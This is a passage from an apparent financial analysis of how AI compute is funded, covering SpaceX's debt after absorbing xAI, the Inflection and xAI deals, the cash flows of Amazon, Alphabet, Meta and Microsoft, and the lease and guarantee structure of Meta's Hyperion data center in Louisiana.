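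It also leaves SpaceX exposed to other labs' money troubles. Anthropic can end its compute deal within months, while SpaceX will probably owe rent on its new chips for years. If a crunch led labs to give up short-term compute, SpaceX would lose income just as borrowing became more expensive.

Lenders have noticed the risk, and the yearly cost of insuring SpaceX's debt rose from about 1.1% in June to 1.97% in October, according to Dong. By the rule used for Oracle, the October figure implies a roughly 15% chance of default over five years. Rating agencies still considered the debt investment grade.

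For now, SpaceX's other businesses and its listing protect its AI spending more than that spending endangers the company. But Gerut reports that analysts expect SpaceX's capital expenditure to reach $197.4 billion in 2028 and its debt to reach $350 billion in 2029. If they are right, SpaceX would have so much debt that a fall in the price of compute could force it to cut back on rockets and satellites to pay for chips.

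### What changes hands

| | Inflection | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | About $650 million in cash | SpaceX shares |
| People | Most of 70 employees | The whole company |
| Chips | Computing clusters | All of xAI's data centers |
| Models | A license that Inflection could also sell to others | Full ownership |
| Customers | Stayed with Inflection | Came with the company |
| Existing debts and contracts | Mostly stayed with Inflection | Came with the company |

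Inflection's staff were probably the most valuable part of the deal. The CMA noted that models quickly become obsolete unless a skilled team keeps developing them. A license to a trained model loses value within months if nobody builds the next version. Microsoft's payment came to more than $9 million for each of Inflection's 70 employees, including those it didn't hire.

An absorbed lab's own research plans are easier to lose. Inflection had focused on emotional intelligence, but its staff then had to fit their ideas into an assistant with a different purpose.

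Voluntary safety promises may also lapse when a lab changes owner. Inflection committed to transparency and security measures at a White House event in July 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million* (2024). Microsoft had made the same commitments, so little was lost when it hired Inflection's staff. In September 2026 it went further and asked for public comments on Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026), a draft code of conduct for its own models. But hiring a lab's staff doesn't oblige the new employer to keep the lab's promises, so a less careful buyer could have dropped them.

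Microsoft doesn't have to publish what the former Inflection team costs or which experiments it runs, but xAI's finances became much easier to examine because SpaceX had to publish audited accounts before it could list. Shareholders may still be unable to do much with this information. Axios wrote in *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) that the listing depended partly on "investor servility to Musk".

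### Could a larger company absorb OpenAI?

All the money Inflection raised equals about 12 days of the cash OpenAI expects to burn in 2026. A buyer could pay for OpenAI in shares, as SpaceX did for xAI, so it wouldn't need $1 trillion in cash. But it would also take on OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle and years of further losses. Only a few companies, including Microsoft, have enough operating cash flow to consider that.

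A buyer could try to avoid OpenAI's bills by copying the Inflection deal, hiring the researchers without taking on the contracts. Oracle and its lenders would then bear much of the cost, and they might have to rent their chips cheaply to the researchers' new employer. This would be far more complicated than the Inflection deal, which moved 70 people, because OpenAI has thousands of staff and its creditors would probably go to court if it lost its most valuable assets but kept its debts.

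The most likely buyers already have a stake in the lab. Microsoft had invested in Inflection and lent it money before the deal, and it owns part of OpenAI. It knows the technology and has an investment to protect, but competition authorities would look closely at a takeover.

The CMA decided that hiring a team can count as a merger even if the buyer takes nothing else. It allowed the Inflection deal because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, was too small to affect competition. OpenAI's ChatGPT, by contrast, received 60% to 70% of visits in the CMA's sample in February 2024, and Google's Gemini received another 10% to 20%. If their shares were still similar, a purchase of OpenAI by Google would be very hard to approve.

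The CMA found that Microsoft has had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut lessons from the CMA's Microsoft OpenAI merger inquiry* explains that a move from influence to control can count as a new merger under British law. Microsoft's new models could make approval of a takeover harder, because the deal would now combine two developers that are starting to compete.

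A severe crunch would strengthen the buyer's case for approval. The CMA compares a merger with what would probably have happened without it, so a takeover does less harm to competition if the lab would otherwise have closed. But the lab would need enough cash to last through the review. The CMA announced its Inflection decision five and a half months after the deal, long after the staff had moved to Microsoft. If OpenAI had to wait that long for permission, it would burn about $21 billion at its expected 2026 rate, slightly more than the $20 billion it was trying to raise this autumn.

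## What Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft can pay from their own cash

Without outside money, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could together keep capital expenditure near its 2026 level but couldn't afford the increase they plan for 2027. Only Microsoft still pays for its data centers and chips entirely from operating cash flow. Amazon has by far the largest shortfall. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft also rent compute to AI labs, so a crunch that hurt the labs would leave these companies with less cash just when the labs needed it.

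### Cash in and cash out

| Third quarter of 2026 | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $42.4 billion | $42.3 billion | $32.8 billion | $58.0 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $75.9 billion | $51.4 billion | $34.9 billion | $39.4 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$33.5 billion | −$9.1 billion | −$2.1 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Share of capital expenditure covered by operating cash flow | 56% | 82% | 94% | 147% |

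The free cash flow figures come from the companies' own results, which 王 (2026) compares in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* ("Five tech giants report, three with negative free cash flow"). Amazon's operating cash flow is its capital expenditure, given by 鲍 in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* ("Cash flow 'burned through'! Amazon's earnings call"), minus its free cash flow shortfall. Some of the spending has little to do with AI, since Amazon's budget also pays for robots and satellites, as D'Innocenzio (2026) notes in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*.

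A single quarter can be misleading. Amazon, for example, takes in a lot of its cash around the winter holidays. Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion over the 12 months to September, which covered about 80% of its capital expenditure. Meta's operating cash flow over the first nine months of 2026 was $96.9 billion, according to 杨 (2026), in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* ("Meta's third-quarter net profit was $9.86 billion"). That was 13% more than it spent.

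Alphabet's operating cash flow fell short of its capital expenditure in the third quarter mainly because capital expenditure had risen to $51.4 billion, from $35.7 billion in the first quarter. Operating cash flow was almost exactly the same as its average for the first two quarters. Alphabet also had unusual outlays, including a $5.2 billion European fine and $3.2 billion for inventory, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Without the fine, operating cash flow would have covered 92% of capital expenditure.

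The companies also count leases differently in capital expenditure. Suppose each takes a five-year finance lease on $10 billion of servers, which accountants treat like a purchase on credit. Microsoft's headline capital expenditure goes up by the full $10 billion when the lease starts. Meta's goes up by about $2 billion a year, because Meta counts only the payments that reduce the debt. Alphabet's figure excludes the lease, as do the cash figures for Amazon and Microsoft in the table.

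Using Microsoft's headline figure of $45.2 billion would reduce its surplus to about $12.8 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts Amazon's spending at $78.7 billion including finance leases, which would increase its shortfall to about $36 billion. The ranking stays the same, so leases don't explain why Microsoft looks so much stronger. None of these methods includes the full cost of the Louisiana data center that Meta will lease from a venture in which it owns 20%.

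### Spending with no outside money

A company that can't borrow or sell shares has this much to spend:

*self-funded spending = operating cash flow − dividends − share buybacks + savings used*

The table leaves out the last three terms for now and compares each company's plan for 2026 with four times its third-quarter operating cash flow.

| | Capital expenditure planned for 2026 | Operating cash flow at the third-quarter rate | Change needed to live within it |
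|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $170 billion | −23% |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | $169 billion | −13% to −18% |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $131 billion | −3% to −10% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $232 billion | None |
| Total | $720–740 billion | $702 billion | |

The totals are close, but Microsoft does not have to use its surplus to replace Amazon's spending. If Microsoft kept to its own plan and the other three spent only the cash they took in, their combined spending would be about $640 billion, 11% to 14% below the plans for 2026. If Microsoft saw a chance to gain on its rivals and spent everything it had, the total would barely fall.

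Dividends would reduce these amounts a little. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle paid $37 billion in dividends in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026). At that rate, they would have about $49 billion a year less for data centers.

Stopping share buybacks would no longer free up much cash. The same five companies spent $81.8 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025 but only $13.6 billion in the same months of 2026, and Alphabet had bought none of its shares this year. A year ago, a hyperscaler short of cash could have stopped its buybacks before cutting data center spending, but most of that money has already gone into the buildout.

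Savings would let the companies keep spending for a while. Suppose Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each had $100 billion they could use. Amazon would use it up in nine months if its shortfall stayed at the third-quarter level. Alphabet must spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for the year, and Meta $49 billion to $59 billion. If they kept spending at that pace and their operating cash flow stayed the same, $100 billion would last Alphabet three to five quarters and Meta four to six. In practice, all three would want to keep some savings, partly to repay old bonds they couldn't refinance.

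These companies could therefore get through a short crunch without changing much. A crunch that lasted into 2028 would be harder to get through, because their planned spending keeps growing. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion between them, and 王 cites an industry forecast of $1.3 trillion for the big technology companies.

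Operating cash flow is growing too. It rose 29% at Amazon over the past year and 13% at Alphabet in the first nine months of 2026. If it grew 20% in 2027 across the four companies, they would generate about $840 billion. That is more than they plan to spend in 2026 but $160 billion short of Fitzgerald's $1 trillion. Without outside money, they would have to give up most of the planned growth in spending. By the earlier estimates, that would slow frontier development but not come close to stopping it.

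### Borrowing with cash to spare

These companies have been raising more money than they immediately need. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares in the third quarter, more than four times its cash shortfall. On October 29, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first sale of dollar bonds since 2017, although it had just reported a surplus of $18.6 billion.

Microsoft probably wanted the money for later. It expects capital expenditure of more than $50 billion in the last quarter of 2026, including leases, and its operating cash flow might not cover spending at that rate plus payments to shareholders for much longer. The sale came during the autumn rebound in AI debt, when neoclouds still couldn't borrow cheaply. Borrowing early also gives a company some protection if lenders later refuse.

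Higher interest rates alone would do little damage, much less than a refusal to lend. If the four companies borrowed $160 billion at 7%, they would pay about $11 billion a year in interest, less than 2% of their current operating cash flow. They could afford that for several years, though the interest would add up.

S&P forecast that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX would have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and would not recover until about 2029, according to 王. Since Microsoft still has a surplus, the forecast presumably describes the six combined, and Oracle and SpaceX worsen the total. Even so, a crunch that began in autumn 2026 would come in the years when the group most needed outside money.

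Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company can fund its plan. He expects sales at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, from $184 billion a year to about $360 billion. At AWS's current profit margin, that would add almost $70 billion a year of operating profit before tax, enough to close this year's gap of about $50 billion. Jassy could well be right about 2028 if Amazon doesn't raise spending much further and can borrow until then. His forecast also depends on customers having the money to buy that much compute.

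### How much of the money comes from AI labs

Some of those customers rely on investors. Microsoft is the clearest case because it publishes what it earns from OpenAI. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that this was $10 billion in the third quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue and more than it made from Xbox. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, describes an analysis that put OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at around 70%.

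Amazon and Alphabet don't publish equivalent figures, but a rough estimate is possible. The three companies' cloud businesses had about $110 billion of revenue in the third quarter:

- AWS: $46.0 billion
- Microsoft's Azure: $33.2 billion
- Google Cloud: $30.7 billion

OpenAI's $10 billion in payments to Microsoft plus Anthropic's entire compute bill of $9.9 billion would be about 18% of that. The estimate is partly inflated because Anthropic also pays other suppliers, such as SpaceX, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft include a share of its revenue as well as cloud rent. But it also leaves out OpenAI's payments to Amazon and everything smaller AI start-ups spend, which would raise the figure.

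The labs make up a larger part of the backlog, which is contracted revenue that the companies haven't yet earned. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* reports a commercial backlog of $677 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, puts Amazon's at $578 billion and Alphabet's at $567.7 billion. OpenAI promised in October 2025 to buy $250 billion of Azure services, and Anthropic has promised at least $475 billion of cloud purchases. Together those promises equal about 40% of the three backlogs, though OpenAI has already used some of its commitment and some of Anthropic's is to other providers.

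The labs provide perhaps a fifth of cloud revenue today and two-fifths of the revenue that customers have promised for later. The existing cloud businesses could survive without the labs, but the case for building so many more data centers depends much more on them.

Alphabet's backlog also includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake. The contract is only 3% of the backlog, but it is another case of a supplier helping to finance its own customer.

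### Microsoft's accounts without OpenAI

If OpenAI stopped paying, Microsoft would lose less than $10 billion in cash, because it hasn't collected all of that money. OpenAI's unpaid bills rose from $6.0 billion at the end of June to $7.2 billion at the end of September, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) ("Microsoft quarterly results"), so Microsoft received about $8.8 billion. Microsoft paid its shareholders $10.2 billion, including $4.4 billion through buybacks.

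| OpenAI payments that Microsoft loses | Operating cash flow | Left after capital expenditure | Left after dividends and buybacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $58.0 billion | $18.6 billion | $8.4 billion |
| Half | $53.6 billion | $14.2 billion | $4.0 billion |
| All | $49.2 billion | $9.8 billion | −$0.4 billion |

Even without OpenAI, Microsoft could have paid for the quarter's data centers and chips and almost all of its dividends and buybacks. This calculation is pessimistic because Microsoft would save on power and taxes, and it could rent some of the chips to someone else or use them for its own models. But rents might be much lower if other customers were short of money too, and Microsoft would probably never collect some of the $7.2 billion.

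A larger loss would be the growth Microsoft was counting on. OpenAI's payments are running at about $40 billion a year, up from $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, and Microsoft is building data centers partly to keep up with that growth. If OpenAI failed, Microsoft could still afford its 2026 spending but would have much less reason to keep increasing it.

### What a crash would do to the others

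Of the four companies, Meta depends the least on AI labs. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion in third-quarter revenue, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Alphabet also has a large advertising business. Google Services, which includes Search and YouTube, had operating income of $39.2 billion, compared with about $11.1 billion at Google Cloud.

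That protects them from a crash limited to AI, but not from a wider recession, because advertisers cut their budgets when their own customers spend less. Alphabet also can't count on rapid growth in advertising. Clicks on Google's ads grew 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months.

Alphabet has also promised $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment. That equals about seven months of its operating cash flow, although any payments would almost certainly be spread over many years. Alphabet would most likely have to pay during a crunch, when it would also need the money for its own data centers.

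Alphabet has also begun selling complete systems built around its own AI chips. Its inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026. If customers canceled their orders, Alphabet would earn no revenue from the money it had spent, but it could install some of the systems in its own data centers, which could give its researchers more chips.

A crash would also reverse paper gains on shares in AI labs. Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of other income before tax in the second quarter, mainly from its investments in Anthropic. Losing such gains wouldn't reduce Amazon's operating cash flow, but it would leave less money for data centers if Amazon had planned to sell the shares to help pay for them.

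Meta's income and most of Microsoft's are roughly independent of the AI boom. Their growth plans depend on it much more, and Amazon currently needs outside money even during the boom.

### Who could force cuts

Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls a majority of its votes, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have about half of the votes at Alphabet, because they own shares that carry ten votes each. Amazon and Microsoft have no comparable arrangement, so a majority of ordinary shareholders could in principle replace the board.

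Meta plans to create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to pay for investments and acquisitions. Selling many new shares normally reduces a founder's voting power, but non-voting shares would make it easier for Meta to raise money without weakening Zuckerberg's control. Buyers may pay less for shares without votes.

Founder control doesn't explain who spends the most. Amazon has the biggest budget and the worst shortfall of the four, although its shareholders have more formal power than Meta's. Shareholders have not yet forced any of the four to make a clear cut in spending. Microsoft's spending in the third quarter was below its forecast of more than $50 billion, Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*. But Microsoft blamed late deliveries of data center capacity from other companies, and it plans to spend more next quarter.

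Investors have objected to Alphabet spending more than its cash flow. Its shares fell 12.64% on October 29, the day after its results, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). This was the company's largest one-day fall since it listed. Estimates made during the day put the loss in market value at $480 billion to $511 billion, more than 50 times the quarter's cash shortfall. Lower-than-expected Google advertising revenue and investment losses that reduced profits also gave investors reasons to sell.

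The fall in its share price did little to Alphabet's ability to raise money. To sell another $12.4 billion of shares, as it did in the third quarter, Alphabet would need to issue about 14% more shares than before the fall. The whole sale would still be less than 0.4% of the company. Alphabet had kept its 2026 spending plan unchanged the day before the fall, so its next results will be a better test of whether the fall changed that plan.

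Mark Schilsky, a technology specialist at JPMorgan whom Ehsan quotes, thinks investors care much more about earnings per share than about free cash flow. If he is right, much of the pressure is still to come, because accountants spread the cost of a server over about six years. Servers and networking equipment made up roughly 65% of Alphabet's spending in the third quarter, or about $33 billion. That will reduce its profit by about $1.4 billion a quarter for the next six years, and each new quarter of spending will reduce profit further.

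Shareholders could therefore become much less patient in 2027 and 2028 even if the companies keep their promises on spending. Amazon's and Microsoft's managers would have to listen. At Meta and Alphabet, the founders could ignore the complaints for longer, but the companies would still need lenders for anything they couldn't pay for from their own cash.

### Would a parent company protect its lab?

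Alphabet could keep its spending within its operating cash flow for a while without taking chips away from Google DeepMind. In the third quarter, its spending exceeded its operating cash flow by $9.1 billion, and about 35% of that spending, or $18 billion, went to data center construction. Canceling about half of the construction would have closed the gap without reducing server purchases, and DeepMind would not have felt the effect for a year or two.

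Bigger budgets would make this harder. If Alphabet spent $73 billion in the fourth quarter with the same operating cash flow, the shortfall would be about $31 billion. Canceling all the construction would save only about $26 billion, so Alphabet would also have to cut spending on servers. It would then have to choose how to divide its chips between DeepMind and its cloud customers, who, unlike DeepMind, have contracts and pay immediately.

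Still, Alphabet has strong reasons to favor DeepMind. The lab's Gemini models support Search and Google Cloud, and falling behind OpenAI or Anthropic could hurt Alphabet far more than losing a few quarters of cloud growth. DeepMind would probably lose some experiments in a long crunch but keep enough compute to train competitive models. Its position would be weaker if Google could buy a better model from another company, as Microsoft could when it absorbed Inflection's team.

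Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, seems willing to cut an older project before cutting AI. Meta's virtual reality division, Reality Labs, lost $4.1 billion in the third quarter, almost twice the company's cash shortfall. Meta expects the division's losses to fall from $18–19 billion in 2026 to about $15 billion in 2027, but it has raised the lower end of its 2026 capital expenditure plan. It launched its first frontier model, Muse Wonder, in the third quarter, according to Meta (2026). However, Reality Labs was losing so much money that it might have shrunk anyway.

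Unlike DeepMind's owner, Alphabet, Meta has no large cloud business to share the cost of its AI chips. Meta admits that its Muse models are very expensive to run for now, but it expects to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If that fails and advertising revenue falls, Zuckerberg would still have the shareholder votes to continue the AI work, but Meta would have less cash to pay for it.

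Amazon has less reason to protect its own frontier work. Jassy expects six to eight comparable frontier models in two or three years, with most businesses using several. Amazon already sells access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and many others, so in a crunch it could cut its own model development and keep selling theirs, provided the labs that make them survive. Amazon would then have a stronger interest in rescuing Anthropic than in competing with it.

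## Meta's Hyperion data center and commitments already made

When Meta owns a data center outright, it can stop building and keep the money it hasn't spent. It has much less freedom at Hyperion, a huge campus in Louisiana that it is building with outside owners and lenders. Meta's promises make it very likely that the buildings will open and the lenders will be repaid, even in a long crunch. But Meta hasn't promised the lenders that it will fill the buildings with chips, which would probably cost twice as much as the buildings.

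### Ninety percent debt

Meta began building Hyperion in December 2024 and sold most of it in October 2025. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% of the venture, and Meta kept 20%. The budget of about $27 billion covers buildings, power, cooling and network connections, according to Meta (2025), but not chips. The campus should open in 2029 with about 2 gigawatts of capacity and could eventually grow to 5 gigawatts.

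Beignet, a special-purpose vehicle, sold $27.3 billion of bonds to fund the project. In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School values the project at about $30 billion, so debt covers about 90% of it. Blue Owl's funds paid only about $2.5 billion for their 80% stake. If the site lost more than a tenth of its value, it would be worth less than the debt.

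Lenders accepted this because Meta is the only tenant and guarantees a minimum value for the site. The guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025). S&P rated the bonds A+, one step below Meta's own rating.

The bonds pay 6.58% interest, about 1.2 percentage points more than Meta's ordinary bonds. *Data Centers* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that this difference adds $5.7 billion of interest over the bonds' life, which Meta will pay through the rent. In return, Meta keeps the debt off its balance sheet, and investors can continue to value it like a software company instead of an owner of expensive buildings.

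The venture will have $1.12 of cash for every $1 due on the debt, Schmedders reports, citing Van Nieuwerburgh, so its cash could fall by about 11% before it missed part of a payment. If Beignet repaid the bonds in equal yearly amounts from 2029 to 2049, it would pay about $2.5 billion a year and have about $300 million to spare. Schmedders calls this margin wafer-thin. As long as Meta stays and can pay, the margin matters much less for Hyperion than it would for a neocloud whose customers come and go, because Meta owes a fixed rent however little it uses the site.

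### Leaving every four years

Meta's first lease runs for four years from 2029, and Meta can renew it until 2049. The first term commits Meta to about $12.3 billion of rent, or $3.1 billion a year, according to Meta (2026). At each renewal date, Meta can leave all or part of the campus. The venture then puts that part up for sale, and Meta covers any shortfall:

*Meta's payment = guaranteed value − sale value (or nothing, if the site sells for more)*

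The guaranteed value for the whole campus starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. The guarantee lasts for the first 16 years, long enough to cover every renewal date. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that the guaranteed amounts are high enough to pay off the bonds.

The table estimates what leaving would cost if the site sold for $10 billion, a third of its present value. It assumes equal yearly debt payments and a guaranteed value that matches the remaining debt.

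| Meta leaves in | Debt still owed | Meta's payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | $24 billion | $14 billion |
| 2037 | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| 2041 | $15 billion | $5 billion |
| 2045 | $9 billion | None |

In the early years, then, Meta can leave cheaply only if somebody else wants the site. Suppose nobody does in 2033. Meta could pay $14 billion to leave then, or pay $12 billion in rent over another four years and $10 billion to leave at the end. Staying costs $8 billion more, or $2 billion a year, which is about a third less than the $3 billion annual rent. Counting interest would make staying look cheaper still, because Meta would pay later. The right to leave is therefore least useful in the kind of slump that would make Meta want to use it.

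Meta's accounts show neither the later rent nor the guarantee as a debt. Under American accounting rules, a company counts the rent from a renewal only if it is quite likely to renew (Van Nieuwerburgh puts the threshold at 70%), and counts a guarantee only if it will probably have to pay. If Meta had a 60% chance of renewing, both the renewal and a payment for leaving would be too unlikely to count. But Meta will almost certainly have to pay one or the other, so it would be strange for it to record no cost for the campus in 2028. Van Nieuwerburgh says one of the two costs is certain, although Meta could leave and owe nothing if the site sold for more than the guaranteed value.

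Hyperion is one of many such deals. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle doubled their lease commitments to $969 billion in 2025, and more than two-thirds of that was not yet on their balance sheets, according to Moody's figures in IFR, a capital markets publication.

### Who loses if Meta stays, leaves or cuts back

If Meta stays until 2049, the lenders get their money back and Blue Owl's funds earn a profit. If the rent stayed at the first term's level, Meta would pay about $62 billion over the 20 years. Meta's shareholders would bear the loss if the computing earned less than it cost.

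In this case the capacity would survive, but Meta might not be the one using it. Bloomberg News reported in July 2026 that Meta might rent spare computing capacity to other companies. CoreWeave's shares fell almost 14% and those of Nebius, another neocloud, fell 17% in one session, according to American Companies' *Meta Platforms Simply Wall Street Analysis Flags AI Infrastructure Risk*. Investors apparently expected Meta to find customers, partly by taking business from the neoclouds.

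If Meta leaves in a weak market, Blue Owl's funds lose their rent and probably their whole investment. Meta pays the shortfall, so the lenders lose money only if Meta can't pay, and $14 billion is less than half of Meta's operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

The effect on computing capacity is harder to predict. The venture's budget doesn't include chips, so Meta would presumably own them and could move them to its other sites. Van Nieuwerburgh expects hyperscalers to shift work from leased data centers to their own if demand for compute shrinks. The buyer of Hyperion would get an empty building with an enormous power supply, which is valuable because a new grid connection takes four years on average. The buyer would install its own chips in an ordinary downturn, but the site might stand empty in a severe one, because builders design these campuses for one tenant and converting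 them is expensive.

A lease on chips works differently. Epoch AI explains that if Anthropic defaults on its lease of Google's chips, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The computing equipment itself would then change hands, probably with much less delay.

Meta could also cut its plans before Hyperion opens, but slowing construction would save it little money because it manages the work and bears the risk of delays. According to *Study*, findvalue23's investment blog post based on S&P's report, Meta pays for any overrun beyond 105% of the budget. On a $27 billion budget, the venture would pay the first $1.4 billion of an overrun and Meta the rest. Meta also owes full rent from June 1, 2029, even if the buildings are late, and gets credits for the delay only gradually. Beignet sold its bonds a year before the autumn squeeze, so the builders don't need to find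 new lenders for the planned budget.

Meta could save far more by not buying chips. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus needs $2.6 billion of buildings and power infrastructure and $5.6 billion of computing equipment. At that rate, Hyperion's 2,064 megawatts would require $26.8 billion for buildings and power, almost exactly the real budget, and about $58 billion for equipment. If Meta bought only half of that equipment, the lenders would still get every payment, but Hyperion would have half the expected computing capacity.

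### Why builders finish what they have started

Money already spent on a data center is a sunk cost, so a sensible owner compares only future costs with future revenue. This favors finishing a half-built site, which needs less money than a new one to produce the same revenue.

Suppose a data center's building costs $10 billion and its chips, which last five years, cost $20 billion. The owner expects it to earn $36 billion over those five years after paying for power and staff. A crash then cuts the forecast to $26 billion. These invented figures leave out interest and anything the building might earn after the five years.

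| Billions of dollars | Planned | Half-built | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already spent | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Still to spend | 30 | 25 | 0 |
| Future earnings | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Gain from going ahead | −4 | +1 | +26 |

The owner should cancel the planned site, finish the half-built one and keep running the completed one. Finishing the half-built site would lose $4 billion overall, but stopping would lose the full $5 billion already spent. Running the completed site would also lose $4 billion, compared with $30 billion if the owner closed it.

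The decision to finish the half-built site is the least secure of these. The owner should stop if expected earnings fell by another $2 billion or the remaining cost rose by $2 billion. Rising costs can also make it sensible to abandon half-built nuclear reactors. If somebody offered more than $1 billion for the unfinished site, the owner should sell. A buyer with cheaper financing or a better use for the power might then complete it, even though the first owner was right to give it up.

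Hyperion is safer than the half-built site in the table because Meta owes the rent whether or not it uses the buildings. The only added costs of using them are chips, power and staff. Meta would have much more freedom over an expansion to 5 gigawatts, since Beignet's bonds fund only the first 2.

### Five-year chips in a twenty-year building

A completed data center keeps this protection only until its chips wear out or become too slow to compete. The owner in the example would then have to find another $20 billion to replace them. If the site could still earn $26 billion over the next five years, refitting it would be worthwhile. If expected earnings had fallen to $18 billion, the owner should run the old chips until their revenue no longer covered power and staff costs, then close or sell the site.

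Van Nieuwerburgh puts the economic life of computing equipment at about five years and notes that Hyperion's four-year leases match the equipment cycle. Meta will therefore probably decide whether to renew its first lease at about the time it needs new chips. Refilling Hyperion with chips every five years at today's prices would cost almost $12 billion a year, nearly four times the rent. The guarantee might persuade Meta to keep the buildings in 2033, but avoiding a $14 billion exit payment would not justify spending $58 billion on chips.

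If chips kept becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, replacing the original computing capacity after five years would cost only about a quarter as much, or roughly $16 billion. That capacity might be enough to keep serving users, but it would do less for frontier development, because rivals with more money would be filling similar buildings with several times as much compute.

The buildings can become outdated too. An ordinary server rack once used 5 to 10 kilowatts, a modern AI rack uses 80 to 120 or more, and the next generation may need up to 250. Hyperion's cooling and power equipment could need an expensive refit long before the last bonds fall due in 2049.

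Bond sales like Beignet's have reduced the danger of large loans falling due together. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) describes a critic of data center finance who now worries less about this, but still sees a mismatch between the industry's assets and its debts. Hyperion's bonds and leases both end in 2049, so the venture avoids CoreWeave's problem of loans and leases that outlast customers' contracts. If Meta leaves early, the venture relies on Meta's guarantee.

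### One rating change, three borrowers

On October 30, 2026, S&P kept Meta's credit rating at AA-, the fourth-highest grade, but changed its outlook from stable to negative. The change means S&P might lower the rating within two years, though it wasn't considering an immediate cut, according to IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026).

*Meta faces S&P downgrade as 2027 AI capex forecast tops $225bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that S&P expects Meta's leverage, or debt relative to earnings, to rise from about 0.1 in 2025 to 1.3 by 2028. A ratio above 1.0, which Meta could reach in 2027, would put its credit rating under pressure. Data center leases are a large part of the problem because S&P counts them like debt. S&P also raised its forecast of Meta's 2027 capital expenditure from $163 billion to more than $225 billion, partly because Meta had not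 published a plan for that year.

S&P lowered the outlooks of Beignet and a second vehicle, Sopaipilla, along with Meta's. Sopaipilla borrowed $12.5 billion for a Meta campus in El Paso, Texas. Funds managed by BlackRock own 80% of the El Paso venture. Its leases follow the same pattern as Hyperion's, and Meta's guarantee starts at about $13 billion, according to Meta (2026). S&P was concerned about Meta's finances, which put both vehicles' ratings at risk without any problem at the Louisiana or Texas sites, because bondholders at both depend on Meta for rent and for protection if it leaves.

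A downgrade would hurt bondholders who wanted to sell, but Beignet would keep the money it has already raised. The effect would be greater on Meta's next project like Hyperion. If lenders charged half a percentage point more on another $27.3 billion, Meta's rent would be about $140 million a year higher, which it could easily afford. The limit on leverage is a stronger reason to hold back, since every large new lease brings Meta closer to a downgrade. But Meta would remain well within investment grade after a one-step cut, and it might decide that more compute was worth a slightly worse rating.

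### Which promises pay for new computing capacity

A commitment binds future spending on AI if the money will create computing capacity that doesn't exist yet. If the money only repays people for something already built, the commitment determines who bears the loss.

| Meta's commitment | What the money does | Binds future development? |
|---|---|---|
| Completing Hyperion | Adds buildings and power | Yes, until the site opens |
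| Firm orders for servers | Adds computing capacity | Yes, until delivery |
| Hyperion's rent to 2033 | Repays lenders and owners | No |
| Guarantee on Hyperion's value | Covers a loss if Meta leaves | No |
| Renewals and replacement chips | Nothing promised | No |

A contract to buy cloud capacity adds new capacity if the provider needs Meta's commitment before it can build a data center. Once the provider has installed the chips, the same contract mainly protects it from losses. One of Meta's agreements is close to a pure backstop: Meta must buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity over five years, but it may owe less if the provider finds other customers.

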